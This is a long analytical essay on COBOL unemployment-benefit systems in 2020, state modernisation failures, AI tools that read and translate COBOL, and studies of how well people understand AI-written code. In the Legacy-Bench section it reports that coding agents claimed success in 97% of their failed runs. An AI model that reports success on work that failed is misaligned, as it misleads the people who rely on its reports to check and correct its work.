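The first drop, from $181 billion to $105 billion, came mainly from the smaller estimate. Scaling $181 billion down from 4.4 points to 2.8 gives $115 billion, or about $129 billion in 2019 prices. The political control is the likely reason the estimate shrank, because without it the current model produces 4.1 points, which is close to 4.4.

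The second drop comes from counting a shorter period, not from new evidence. In both recent versions, the GDP figure is the 2.8% times the fraction of the year counted times a year's spending in the COBOL states on the kinds of things people buy by card. That spending excludes housing, health care, cars, financial services and spending by non-profits, which leaves about half of all consumption. The 2024 version counted four-fifths of a year, which implies a spending base of about $4.7 trillion. Keeping that base but counting only the 121 days when the federal government was paying its $600 weekly supplement gives about $44 billion. The estimated harm per day has hardly changed since 2024. Navarrete presents the shorter period as the conservative choice.

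Other reasonable choices would make the total much larger or much smaller. According to Navarrete's 2024 version, including every category of consumption would have brought its figure to about $210 billion. Applying the 95% range for the spending gap to the current figure gives anything from about $3 billion to $77 billion, so "at least $40 billion" is hard to justify. Some of what people buy by card is also imported, and buying less of it does not reduce American GDP.

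The price adjustment may also be wrong. The formula multiplies spending by the rise in prices from 2012 to 2019, which is correct if the spending figures are in 2012 dollars. But both versions describe the figures as nominal 2019 spending in 2012 dollars, which is contradictory. If the figures are nominal, they needed no adjustment, and the totals are about 12% too high.

For scale, the 28 states have about 200 million people, so $40 billion is roughly $200 each over four months.

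### Caution about COVID-19

The most serious rival explanation is that COBOL states leaned Democratic, and people in Democratic states were more careful about the virus. Google's phone-location data show that residents of COBOL states spent more time at home after the emergency declaration, though their case and death rates were similar to those elsewhere. People who stay at home spend less in restaurants even when benefits arrive on time.

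The study uses Trump's 2016 vote share as a proxy for this caution. In the model, spending fell about 0.3 points less for each extra point of Trump's vote share. Weighted by population, Trump had won 44.4% of the vote in COBOL states and 48.8% in the others. Multiplying that 4.4-point difference by 0.3 gives 1.3 points, which is how much the estimate falls when vote share is added to the model. If caution varied between states in ways that the 2016 vote does not capture, the remaining estimate of 2.8 points still includes some of its effect.

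The synthetic control robustness check is weaker than it looks because its comparison groups differed politically from the COBOL states. The method compares each COBOL state with a weighted mix of non-COBOL states chosen to resemble it on 15 characteristics, and it gives an even larger gap of 3.7 to 4.8 points. The mixes had an average Trump vote between 48.4% and 49.0%, no closer to the COBOL states' 44.4% than the unmatched group's average. States with Republican governors made up 75% to 90% of the mixes by weight, compared with 46% of the COBOL states. With politics this poorly matched, an estimate near the 4.1 points from the model with no political control is to be expected.

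In a second, more informative check, Navarrete assigned the COBOL label to 28 states at random, 1,000 times, and re-estimated the model each time. The gap for the real grouping was significant at the 10% level but evidently not at the usual 5%. This means that between 5% and 10% of the random groupings gave a gap at least as large as the real one.

The COBOL gap is larger for groceries, clothes and other everyday goods (3.4 points) than for restaurants, hotels and other in-person services (2.8 points), which gives some support to the benefits explanation. Late benefits would reduce spending on everyday goods too, because households without income cut back on shopping. Leftover caution should mostly reduce spending on in-person services, where the Trump vote matters about six times as much in the model as it does for everyday goods. Other federal aid does not explain the gap, because emergency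 business loans, stimulus payments and food benefits came to similar amounts per person in both groups of states.

The pattern by income is harder to explain. The gap is about 3 points in the two middle quarters of the income range. It is small and uncertain in the top quarter, as expected, since few high earners lost their jobs. But it is only 1.4 points in the bottom quarter, where people had the least savings while they waited. Navarrete suggests that the poorest claimants may have been more persistent in completing the application. The estimate for that group is also very imprecise, so a gap of 3 or 4 points is quite possible.

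The size of the estimated effect is a bigger problem. Navarrete cites an estimate by the economist Peter Ganong and colleagues that the whole $600 supplement raised national spending by 2.7%. Card purchases make up about half of consumption, so a 2.8-point fall in them is about 1.4% of the total. COBOL systems would have cancelled about half of the supplement's effect on spending in their states, although only two to four more claimants in every hundred waited over 70 days. Some of the difference could come from effects outside Ganong's estimate, such as shops laying off staff when customers stop coming, or from people who gave up on applying.

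New recipients of regular benefits rose less steeply in COBOL states than elsewhere, and Navarrete estimates from this shortfall that 4.5 million people never got benefits. The shortfall nearly disappears once the model accounts for how generous each state's benefits were, and Navarrete treats it as only suggestive. Without those missing claimants, the measured delays seem unlikely to have reduced spending by as much as 2.8 points. Late payments probably reduced spending in the COBOL states, but by less than that.

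*Essays on the Macroeconomic and Measurement Consequences of Government Systems* (Navarrete 2024), a doctoral dissertation, includes a companion study written with three co-authors. It finds that COBOL states had 6.6% fewer business applications per person from March to July 2020. Its explanation is that prompt benefits gave unemployed people the money and time to start a business. The gap is plausibly a second effect of slow payment, but the study splits the states in the same way, so any bias in that split affects both results.

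### Fewer long delays before the pandemic

The delay figures are more useful than the spending figures for judging the software, because late payments depend on fewer things besides the benefits system. Before the pandemic, from January 2019 to February 2020, long delays were rare everywhere, averaging 0.9% of first payments, and surprisingly, they were rarer in the COBOL states than in the others.

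From June to December 2020, the average state made 18.7% of its first payments after more than 70 days, about twenty times the earlier rate. The increase was very large both in states with COBOL systems and in states with newer ones. An extra 2.1 percentage points in the COBOL states is about a tenth of their long delays, and the larger estimates of around 4 points would be about a fifth. The other 80% to 90% would have happened even if the COBOL states had done no worse than the others.

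The extra 2.1 points is less certain than its published margin of error suggests. Navarrete calculates the margin of error by grouping the data by state for spending, but by month for delays. Grouping by month doesn't account for the fact that a badly run office is late month after month, which makes seven late months from one state weaker evidence than one late month from each of seven states. The two groups' delay rates had also begun to converge just before the emergency, so a little of the 2.1 points may come from that earlier trend.

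Still, the reversal fits Naur's idea of a dead program that keeps running. While an old benefits system pays ordinary claims on time, no one has reason to ask how many people could still modify it. But a thoroughly understood system with little spare capacity would also have worked well in 2019 and failed suddenly in 2020. The surge and the new federal rules arrived within two weeks of each other in every state, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

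### Wisconsin's rejected claims

In Wisconsin, one of the COBOL states, the benefits system had about 8.6 million lines of code, which programmers had been extending for 50 years. The system rejected claims it could not process and passed them to the Adjustment and Special Programs unit. It had rejected between 50,000 and 100,000 claims a year in earlier years, but in 2020 it rejected more than 250,000, and the unit grew from 16 people to 140. In June 2020 the department was still working through claims from March.

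The unit's staff grew to almost nine times its earlier size, while rejections rose to only two and a half to five times their earlier level. Navarrete attributes the difference to the new federal programmes, which made each rejected claim more complicated. Many of the 140 staff were also new to the job, and they joined during the year, so the unit had fewer than 140 people for much of it.

New Jersey had a similar bottleneck in the claims that specialists adjusted by hand. In both states the program worked as written and passed exceptions to people, which was manageable while exceptions were rare. Few people knew how to settle an unusual claim correctly, and Wisconsin had 16 of them at the start of 2020. Whether programmers could have automated more of the work depends on how well they understood the code, and there is no record of anyone testing that.

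Navarrete partly blames COBOL itself, describing such systems as tangled "spaghetti code" and saying that newer languages need about half as many lines. By that estimate, Wisconsin's system would still have had more than 4 million lines in a modern language, far too many for anyone to memorize. Length and age make a system harder to learn, but they matter much less to people who already know it. The Social Security Administration's central systems were about four times the size of Wisconsin's, and its staff changed them quickly in 2000 because they already knew the code.

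### States that had already replaced COBOL

Florida replaced its system in 2013 with one called CONNECT, which had serious faults from the start. According to The Century Foundation, more than 400,000 claims documents got stuck at launch in a queue for "unidentified" items, where nobody could process them. The state also began requiring claimants to report five job contacts a week and accepted the reports only through the new website. In the following year, it disqualified more than twice as many people for being unavailable for work or not looking for it, although weekly claims fell by 20%. Federal civil rights officials found that the online requirement discriminated against people with limited English.

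The comparison between states counts Florida among those without COBOL, so any of these faults that remained in 2020 would make the COBOL states look better.

Some of Florida's harm came from policy. A rule requiring five job contacts a week disqualifies people whatever language the software is written in. But the software gave claimants only one way to comply, which made the rule much harsher. An office that had tested the website with claimants would have foreseen this.

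Other replacements went wrong in ways that had little to do with old code. Massachusetts got its new system two years late and $6 million over budget. The system generated so many questionnaires for claimants that processing slowed and phone waiting times doubled. Tennessee's new system, from a different supplier, also produced unnecessary questions, which staff had to clear one by one. The backlog of claimants' own questions reached 82 days, and errors in moving data from the old system also delayed payments. Legislative auditors concluded that the state had rushed the launch.

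These were common results. The Century Foundation reports that by 2016, 26% of the states' replacement projects had failed and been scrapped, 38% were late, over budget or missing important features, and 13% were unfinished. Fewer than a quarter had gone more or less as planned. Later projects went better, partly because suppliers could reuse products tested in earlier states' difficult projects. The foundation's analysis of federal data found that many states paid claims faster after modernising, but they also denied more of them, and the quality of their decisions fell. Navarrete's delay figures measure only the speed of payment, not denials or the quality of decisions.

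Replacement also looks more expensive than Navarrete assumes. Wisconsin signed a contract in 2021 to modernise its system for up to $16.5 million over four years. At that price, all 28 COBOL states could modernise for less than $500 million. At the $200 million New Jersey estimated for replacing its own system, 28 replacements would cost $5.6 billion. That is still well below $40 billion but above the bottom of the range consistent with the spending data, and some of the money would go to projects that never worked.

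Federal money for such projects has since shrunk. Congress halved a planned $2 billion in 2023, and in May 2025 the Department of Labor began telling states to return the money they had not spent, according to The Century Foundation's *Our Unemployment System Needs Modernizing Trump Is Doing the Opposite*.

Michigan's replacement system is the most instructive because it failed first and then did well. The state installed it in 2013, and its automatic fraud checks falsely accused more than 20,000 people of collecting benefits improperly. Less than a year before the pandemic, a new governor put someone who had represented claimants in charge of the agency. When claims surged, the new managers looked for points where the system held up payments without good reason and switched those holds off. Michigan became the second-fastest at processing new benefits among the ten states with the most claims,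 and one of the first to pay the self-employed.

The software stayed largely the same, but the people running it now knew where it stopped claims and wanted it to stop fewer. The Century Foundation and its partners campaign for easier access to benefits, so they had reason to favor this account, and switching off checks can let fraud through. Even so, this is the clearest case from 2020 of an agency speeding up payments by working out what its own system was doing.

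### Age and lost understanding

Navarrete acknowledges using COBOL as a marker for antiquated systems in general. A state that still had it was also more likely to have an old mainframe and a clumsy website with no mobile version, and Navarrete accepts that the language may not explain the whole gap. The findings are therefore compatible with Hicks's view that the websites failed while the COBOL kept running. The study also has no variable that measures how well a state's programmers understood its system. A COBOL state with 20 programmers who had long experience of the system gets the same value as one with a single programmer about to retire.

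The delay figures are also poorly suited to finding lost understanding because they cover only regular benefits, whose eligibility rules changed least in 2020. Programmers had relatively little to change to pay those claims. A team that did not know its code would have struggled most with the new programmes, which the federal reports leave out. Staff working on the new programmes may have neglected regular claims, so the figures could include some of that difficulty, but the 2.1 points probably reflect the surge in claims more than the rule changes.

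A better test would be whether states with more staff who had changed the system before took fewer days to start paying under each new federal programme. Comparing only COBOL states would hold the language constant. New Jersey took about the average time to start the new programmes, which is weak evidence, from a single state, against the idea that old code made rule changes much slower.

The gap between the groups also does not set an upper limit on the cost of lost understanding, because any such cost that both groups share drops out of the comparison. The gap would be an upper limit only if the 22 states with newer systems understood them, and some plainly did not. Minnesota owns the code of its 2007 system, but Washington bought a proprietary product, and The Century Foundation advises states to make suppliers train agency staff to change the system themselves. An agency whose staff cannot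 do this has either lost its understanding to a contractor or never had it.

Comparing states also misses a harm common to all of them. Wendell Primus, an adviser to the Speaker of the House, told Navarrete that policymakers settled for a flat $600 instead of a share of wages because the state systems were difficult to reprogram. His account is much better evidence than a blog post would be that old software shaped the law. Claimants in Florida and Wisconsin got the same $600, so comparing the two states cannot detect the harm done by the compromise.

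## AI models that read and translate COBOL

An AI model can read a COBOL program in minutes, describe it in plain English and rewrite it in Java. In the 1990s organisations paid programmers to read COBOL, and in 2020 some states had very few people who could. If a model can now do this for a few dollars, lost understanding is much cheaper to recover, and an organisation could reasonably wait until it needs the knowledge. Tests from 2026 partly support this reasoning. The best models reproduce what a COBOL program does with high accuracy, but none of the tests measured whether people understood the program better afterwards.

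Automatic translation of COBOL is decades old. Ruchir Puri, chief scientist at IBM Research, told Fortune (2023) that the older translators turn spaghetti COBOL into spaghetti Java. They apply fixed rules, so the new program behaves like the old one and is just as hard to understand. Puri was promoting IBM's AI translator, which was supposed to produce readable Java.

### How an AI-assisted migration works

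Migrating a working program means rewriting it in another language or for another platform while keeping its behaviour. In an AI-assisted migration, an agent (a language model that can open files, run commands and edit code) writes most of the code.

The team first maps which programs exist, which ones call each other and which files they share. In the invented benefits office, the team should discover at this stage that the cheque program also reads CLAIM-FILE. Microsoft (2025) advises teams to chart the chains of calls between COBOL modules, mainly to help the human engineers, and to separate utility code that a modern library could replace. A parser, a program that breaks code into its grammatical parts, can do much of this mapping without AI.

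Next the agent extracts the business rules and writes them in plain language. It might translate the benefits fragment as "claimants born before 1935 go through the pension offset". A benefits specialist can compare that sentence with the law without knowing COBOL.

The team also needs tests, and it usually takes the expected results from the old system. It runs a few thousand saved claims through the COBOL program and stores the resulting payments. These tests preserve the old program's mistakes along with its rules. Because the old program uses two-digit years, it sends the claimant born in 2003 through the pension offset, so a new program that treats this person correctly fails the test. Someone who knows what the office meant to do then has to decide whether the new program has fixed a mistake or introduced one.

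The agent then translates the program and corrects the translation until it passes the tests. Finally, the team runs both versions side by side on real claims and investigates every difference.

This procedure suits batch jobs, which take a file of inputs at a set time and produce a file of outputs. New Jersey's overnight run of unemployment claims is one example. Batch jobs make up 30% to 50% of COBOL migrations, according to Cognition (2026), which sells the coding agent Devin. Systems that serve users in real time are harder to migrate, because their behaviour depends on a database that keeps changing, and a team has no clean pairs of inputs and outputs to test against. In April 2026 Cognition considered agents unable to migrate these systems on their own.

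### A rule with a missing condition

Public tests of AI on COBOL go back to March 2024, when Bloop's *Evaluating LLMs on COBOL* introduced 146 short programming exercises, converted from a well-known Python set, with an average of six tests each. The exercises measured whether a model could write a small new COBOL program from a full statement of what it should do, so they had little bearing on systems that nobody understands.

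Interest grew sharply in early 2026, when the AI company Anthropic promoted its agent Claude Code as a tool for understanding COBOL systems and IBM's market value fell by $40 billion. Rosenbaum's *Can Claude Code Really Understand COBOL Applications?* tests the agent, running the model Opus 4.6, on two public programs that Medicare had used to calculate hospice payments (4,692 lines) and outpatient payments (18,835 lines). Medicare had replaced its programs of this type with Java versions by January 2022. Rosenbaum's team removed the comments, wrote a prompt of about 800 words asking for the business rules, and ran it three times on each program.

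One rule in the hospice program shows how an extraction can go wrong. The program applies a certain payment formula if the claim has revenue code 0652, more than zero units of care and fewer than 32 units. The formula is 98.19 times the local wage index, plus 44.72. Claude's version of the rule left out the condition that the units must be above zero. For an area with a wage index of 1, the two versions give:

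| Units on the claim | The program | Claude's version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Formula does not apply | $142.91 |
| 16 | $142.91 | $142.91 |
| 40 | Formula does not apply | Formula does not apply |

If a programmer built the new system from Claude's description, it would pay $142.91 on each claim with no units of care. Rosenbaum expects the system to overpay every such claim until somebody notices, though an earlier check may reject these claims first. Finding out would require reading the code again, which the description was supposed to make unnecessary.

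The 32 comes from Medicare's billing rules, and even a perfect extraction would not have explained it. Hospices report continuous home care in 15-minute units, so 32 units are eight hours, and Medicare pays the lower routine rate for a shorter day.

Rosenbaum's team checked 280 rules from the best run on the hospice program. Eleven had lost a condition, seven contained misattributions such as the wrong year for a feature, and 20 had descriptions too vague to use, such as "Sum, move, zero." About one rule in seven was therefore faulty, if no rule had two faults. Claude did much worse on the larger program. Across the three runs, it mentioned only 24% to 35% of the program's paragraphs (COBOL's named blocks of code), and it never extracted a rule from the paragraph that calculates the main payment. It found 140 to 226 rules per run, and the run with the most rules had nine wrong dollar amounts,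 including a limit of $1,300 where the code has $1,288.

Rosenbaum considers this a structural limitation. An agent chooses what to read next based on what it has already read, so nothing guarantees that it visits every paragraph, and a reviewer cannot spot a rule missing from the list. The danger is real, but the remedy is fairly simple. A parser can list all the paragraphs, and a script can give them to the model one at a time and reject the result until each has an entry. Another script can check every dollar amount against the source. Rosenbaum recommends a similar approach, in which exact analysis produces the findings and AI only puts them into words. His firm, Swimm, works on understanding legacy code, so the recommendation suits its business.

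The result therefore shows the weakness of an agent working alone, using a model that Anthropic had replaced several times by the end of 2026. The task was also harder than some real ones because the comments had been removed from the code. New Jersey's auditor, for example, learned much about changes to the state's unemployment system from comments in its code.

### Why a wrong decimal raises no alarm

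Factory, which sells a coding agent called Droid, published a much larger test, *Legacy-Bench*, on 1 April 2026 (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, 2026). The test has hundreds of tasks in old languages, 46% of them in COBOL. Agents had to repair faults, add functions or migrate programs, and their code had to pass hidden tests. Twelve combinations of model and agent solved between 16.9% and 42.5% of the tasks. The same models scored above 70% on two popular tests that use modern languages.

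In 97% of the failures, the agent ended by reporting success. Tchourakov and colleagues give the example of a payroll program in which the agent calculated a health deduction of $275 instead of $125. The mistake made the totals wrong too, but 24 of the 29 tests still passed.

COBOL makes such mistakes easy to miss because a number field has a fixed size, and a program can put a wrong number into it without stopping. The weekly benefit in the invented claims file has three digits before the decimal point and two after. Suppose a programmer in 2020 adds the $600 federal supplement like this:

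```cobol
    COMPUTE NEW-TOTAL = WEEKLY-BENEFIT + 600
    MOVE NEW-TOTAL TO WEEKLY-BENEFIT
```

A claimant on $231 has a total of $831, which fits in the field. If the benefit is $450, the total is $1,050, which is one digit too long, so the MOVE drops the leading 1 and the claimant gets $50. The program keeps running, and its output has the right length and a plausible amount. Every test with a benefit below $400 passes because the total still fits.

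The decimal point adds another risk. COBOL programs often pack two digits into each byte without storing the decimal point, so only the declaration in the program sets its position. If a translator declares one decimal place instead of two, the bytes for $125.00 are read as $1,250.0, which is also a valid number. When something goes badly wrong in a Java program, it usually stops with an error message and a line number that an agent can use to correct the fault. On Legacy-Bench, agents did best at repairing faults in Java and worst at repairing faults in COBOL.

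The translation also has to reproduce the dropped digit, unless someone decides it shouldn't. A Java version with ordinary decimal arithmetic would pay the claimant $1,050. The office almost certainly wants that result, but the comparison with the old system would report it as an error.

On average, the agents succeeded about twice as often at repairing faults as at adding functions, and about twice as often at adding functions as at migrating programs. COBOL migrations rarely worked. Across all COBOL tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest, at 34.8%, and Opus 4.6 scored lowest among the leading models, at 18.1%. Of the 44 tasks that no model solved, 31 were in COBOL.

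Legacy-Bench may have been harder than ordinary work because each agent got a single attempt. But it was easier in that the agents worked on ordinary computers with an open-source COBOL compiler, and the test only approximated the mainframe's own software for scheduling jobs and handling transactions. Factory also reports that Droid beat the model makers' own agents running the same models, but outsiders can check this only on the ten tasks that Factory published.

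### The results of late 2026

Better testing can catch some of these silent errors. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (Lingamneni, 2026) presents a method that searches for inputs on which a COBOL program and its Java translation might differ. The method replaces databases and other outside connections with stand-ins so that both programs can run on an ordinary computer. An agent then generates inputs to exercise paths through the code that have not yet been tested. When a condition prevents the programs from reaching a path, the method makes matching changes to both programs to bypass it.

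Lingamneni tried this on three programs of 430 to 4,114 lines. The tests reached nearly every branch (a possible outcome of a decision in the code) in the two open-source programs and 91.9% of the branches in the third, which resembled a company's working system. The Java matched the COBOL in every accepted test, a strong result for the paths the tests reached. The untested 8% of branches in the third program probably handle rare cases, where forgotten rules are most likely to be. Wisconsin's unemployment system was about 2,000 times as long as the longest of these programs.

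OpenAI published much higher scores for its own models on 19 October 2026. OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* presents two new tests, one of building new software and one of migrating COBOL applications to C++, Java, Kotlin, Python or Rust. Miranda (2026), in *ChatGPT ya programa en COBOL*, explains the two figures that press reports give for the migration test. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 86.6% of the time at low reasoning effort, and 97.9% of the time when it could work more exhaustively. The difference comes from how long the model worked on each task, since the model and the test were the same.

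A migration counted as a success only if it passed every hidden test and its output matched the original's byte for byte, so the payroll program that passed 24 of 29 tests would have failed. Even at a 97.9% success rate, about one migration in 48 had a detected error, and that figure excludes any errors the hidden tests missed.

In the other OpenAI test, a model has to build a database engine from scratch in each of 20 languages. In COBOL, the success rate rose from 10.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 72.1% for GPT-6 Astra, which averaged 87.4% across all the languages.

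The best independent check is *Code Migration* (2026) by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models but does not make any. *Code Migration* has each model translate working programs into other languages and grades each translation by the share of hidden tests it passes. Thirty of the programs are in modern languages, and each must be rewritten in four others. Ten more must be translated from COBOL to Java. In the version 1.0 results of 29 October, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 69.8%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 68.2% and GPT-6 Astra with 67.7%.

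These scores combine the two groups of programs, with three times as much weight on the modern ones. Because Vals AI also lists the modern scores separately, the COBOL score is four times the overall score minus three times the modern one:

| Model | Overall | Modern languages | COBOL to Java (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.8% | 69.8% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 68.2% | 67.6% | 70% |
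| GPT-6 Astra | 67.7% | 67.5% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 65.5% | 70% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 65.1% | 63.5% | 70% |
| Mistral Large 4 Preview | 30.6% | 17.4% | 70% |

About 25 of the 79 models score 70% on COBOL, allowing for rounding, and none scores higher. Some of these are weak models, such as the last one in the table. Several others score almost exactly 60%, one almost exactly 50%, and one almost exactly 40%. The most likely explanation is that these models passed every test for seven, six, five or four of the ten COBOL programs, and that no model passed any test for three of the programs. If so, those three programs were either far too hard or had faulty tests, and no model could score above 70%.

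Vals AI has since replaced version 1.0 with version 1.1, which uses revised test suites and a different harness (the software through which a model runs commands and edits files). Scores from the two versions therefore can't be compared, and the revision may well have changed the COBOL ceiling.

Taken this way, the Vals AI result agrees with OpenAI's high figure, since GPT-6.1 Sol would have solved every COBOL program that any model could. It also suggests that reading COBOL is much easier for a model than writing it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which built the database engine in COBOL only 10.9% of the time, reached the 70% ceiling when it translated COBOL into Java. Factory also found that agents translated Fortran, an old language for scientific computing, into C++ far more successfully than they wrote new Fortran.

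Factory's own finding that COBOL migrations rarely worked is harder to reconcile with the Vals AI results. Factory tested older models, but GPT 5.5, which is also older, reached the maximum score on the Vals AI programs, so the difference between the tests probably matters more than the age of the models. Factory's tasks included packed decimals, mainframe character codes and output files in which one misplaced byte is a failure. The October scores are good evidence of how models handle self-contained programs of moderate size, but weaker evidence of how they would handle a system that exchanges files with 40 others.

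The price has certainly fallen. GPT-6.1 Sol took 96 minutes and $6.51 over an average Vals AI migration.

### Morgan Stanley and the Social Security Administration

The investment bank Morgan Stanley has used AI mainly to describe old code. In January 2025 it introduced DevGen.AI, an in-house tool based on OpenAI's models that turns old code into plain-English specifications. The bank's programmers then write the new versions. The bank told The Wall Street Journal that by June the tool had processed 9 million lines of code and saved 280,000 hours of work.

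That is about 140 working years, or one hour for every 32 lines. In the 1990s, the Social Security Administration (SSA) had allowed about one hour for every 50 lines to find and change dates, so an hour for 32 lines is believable for working out what unfamiliar code does. But the figure is the bank's own estimate of the time needed for work that nobody did. It does not show how many of the specifications were wrong, or how long programmers spent checking them.

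In March 2025 Wired reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, wanted to move the Social Security Administration's systems off COBOL within months, probably using AI for some of the translation. The agency had more than 60 million lines of COBOL, and its own 2017 modernisation plan had allowed five years.

With language models, reading the code would no longer be the obstacle. Sixty million lines come to perhaps 600 million tokens, the word fragments that these models process. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used an average of 352 million tokens per Vals AI migration. At 400 lines a day each, 1,200 programmers would need six months to read the same 60 million lines.

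Checking the results is a much larger job. SSA pays about 70 million people, so an error in one payment in a thousand would affect about 70,000 people every month. Some rules apply only once a year, when benefits rise with prices or employers report earnings, and running the old and new systems side by side for a few months could miss them. SSA's Year 2000 programme took ten years even though it changed only the dates.

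At the end of 2025, the Social Security Administration was still paying benefits with its COBOL programs and had announced no completed migration. This is weak evidence for or against AI translation, because the agency published no trial of it.

### IBM's reply

IBM, which makes the mainframes that run most of this code, responded within days to the excitement of early 2026. Thomas (2026) argued in *Lost in Translation* that translating code is different from modernising a platform. A COBOL program on a mainframe relies on the operating system, database, transaction software and security system around it. In his view, the real work is to redesign the data, replace that surrounding software and keep the same speed and reliability, and translating the COBOL does none of this.

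A small example supports his point. IBM mainframes encode characters differently from most other computers, so they sort letters before digits, while most other machines sort digits before letters. Suppose two programs in the benefits office each sort claims by case number, and a third matches the two lists by reading down both in order. If the office moves one of the sorting programs to a new machine, case A12 comes after case 7B3 in one list and before it in the other, and the third program fails to match them. Each line of the translation is correct, and the programmer could not find the problem by reading the source, because the machine determines the order of the characters.

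New Jersey's experience in 2020 also supports his view. A perfect Java translation of the state's benefit calculation would not have shortened the queue of claims waiting for an agent.

Thomas's argument has limits. By his own figure, about 40% of COBOL runs on Windows, Linux and other systems that are not mainframes. IBM had also been selling translation from COBOL to Java since 2023. Thomas is enthusiastic about using AI to understand code as long as the code stays on the mainframe. He reports that a social insurance organisation used IBM's assistant to find unnecessary COBOL in about 30 minutes instead of eight hours.

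Most of the published evidence comes from companies with a product to sell, and each of them reached a conclusion that suits its product:

| Publisher | What it sells | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Swimm (Rosenbaum) | Analysis of legacy code | AI needs exact program analysis to work from |
| Factory (Tchourakov and colleagues) | The agent Droid | Droid does better than the model makers' own agents |
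| Cognition | The agent Devin and the code editor Windsurf | Agents can migrate batch jobs, and Windsurf helps with live systems |
| OpenAI | AI models | Its models have become much better at COBOL |
| IBM (Thomas) | Mainframes and a code assistant | AI is a reason to do more on the mainframe |

The conclusions may all be correct, since they concern different tasks, but Vals AI is the only publisher without an obvious stake in the answer.

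### Which kinds of understanding the tools recover

AI tools are best at recovering knowledge of what a system does. For a self-contained program with good tests, a late-2026 model can usually produce a translation that behaves exactly like the original. But an office that accepts the translation without studying it has a Java program that none of its staff has read, and it still doesn't understand the system. People learn from the descriptions these tools write of the code, but the one careful audit of such descriptions, which used an older model, found about a seventh of them faulty.

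Programmers can partly recover the knowledge of what a change would break, and tests made from old outputs help more with this than the translation does. A programmer who wants to raise the cut-off of 35 can make the change, rerun 10,000 saved claims and see whose payments change, without first understanding the whole program. This works for every program in the collection, which includes the one that prints cheques only if someone added it. It cannot reveal an effect on a file that another agency reads, or on a clerk who corrects one kind of claim by hand every Friday.

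The tools can recover the reason for a rule only if someone wrote that reason down where the model can reach it. The reason for the 32 units of hospice care is in a public manual, so a model that knows Medicare's rules could supply it. Many reasons were never public. *The Invisible Codebase* gives the example of a $9,500 threshold that a bank adopted in 1994 because of a letter from a regulator, and that survives only as a number in the code. The essay predicts that a migration that ignores such history will pass its tests and then fail in production.

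That prediction is too strong, because a faithful translation copies the 9,500 along with everything else and works as well as the old program did. Problems start later, when the regulator withdraws the guidance and nobody connects the withdrawal with the number. A model asked about the threshold might also give a plausible but wrong reason for it. The staff would have no way to tell, and a confident wrong reason could do more harm than admitting that the reason is unknown.

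AI has therefore made part of the recovery work very cheap, and an organisation's savings depend on how much of the total cost that part made up. In the middle estimate for the Year 2000 repairs, finding and analysing dates took about $15 of every $100 spent, and testing took $36. Making the date work free would have saved at most the $15. Automatic test-writing might also have cut the $36, but somebody would still have had to decide which of the old system's outputs were right.

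## How well people understand software that AI wrote

A team that builds new software with AI may not understand it even on the day they finish it, much like an office that accepts an AI translation of its COBOL without reading it. Experiments from 2026 suggest that people understand code less well when a model writes it for them, though the gap depends heavily on how they use the model. There is less evidence about large systems, and most of it comes from people who build coding tools or who write about the problem because it worries them.

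### Searching for planted faults

Oertel and colleagues compared how well people understood code they had written, code they had generated and code they had never seen. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. The three small Java tasks were removing the last line break from a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating an invoice. Each participant wrote one program alone and another with a chat model, and only read the description of the third. The researchers then planted faults in all three programs, such as a plus changed to a minus, and asked the participants to find them. They had not told the participants about this step beforehand, so the participants had no reason to study their code unusually closely.

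| | Self-written | Written with the model | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to write the program | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | None |
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Time spent looking for faults | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

People found 11% more faults in their own code than in generated code and finished 20% faster. The difference in faults found was small in absolute terms, because each program had four faults and people found about 3.5 in their own code and 3.2 in generated code. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, finding a fault took an estimated 22% less time in self-written code, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 38%. The gap between generated and unseen code was much larger, at 52%. People who had prompted a model, judged its answers and fitted them into a program had evidently learned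 a good deal about the result.

Writing the code helped participants partly because they remembered it. They said they had remembered the original line for 59% of the faults they found in their own code, compared with 34% in generated code. The gap could shrink over the following months as authors forget their code, or grow if they remember the reasons for a design long after they have forgotten the lines.

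The model saved ten minutes of programming and added 30 seconds of searching. That is a very good trade if the missed faults do little harm, but the programs were very easy to relearn. Each was a single method, a named block of code that does one job, and participants needed only about four minutes to search one they had never seen. A million-line system would take far longer to reread. A single method also has few of the hidden connections that make large systems dangerous to change, such as the cheque program's reliance on the layout of CLAIM-FILE. The experiment therefore probably understates the harm of not understanding a large system.

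The model was weak by the standards of late 2026. The researchers ran a compressed version of Qwen3-32B on their own hardware, with its reasoning mode switched off. In their trials it failed the grading task on all ten first attempts, so participants often had to correct its work. Oertel and colleagues think a stronger model might give people less to correct, and so less reason to study the code, but might also write code that is closer to what they expect and therefore easier to follow.

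Participants who kept more of the model's lines and copied more of the task description into their prompts took longer to find faults. Ten admitted they had checked the generated code only superficially. One had stopped as soon as the tests passed and added, "That's a problem for my future self."

### Learning a library and extending a website

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 developers learning Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once. The developers had 35 minutes for two exercises, and half of them could use a chat assistant capable of writing the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where the two researchers did this work, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished the exercises about two minutes sooner, which could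 be due to chance.

The quiz tested knowledge of the Trio library rather than of the code people had just produced. Still, a developer who doesn't know how Trio handles errors will struggle to judge whether a model has used the library correctly.

The researchers also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns. Average scores ranged from 65% to 86% in the three patterns where people asked for explanations or asked only about concepts, and from 24% to 39% in the three where people left most of the writing or debugging to the assistant. Only 26 people had the assistant, so each average comes from only a few people. They also chose their own way of working, and the most curious developers might have scored well anyway.

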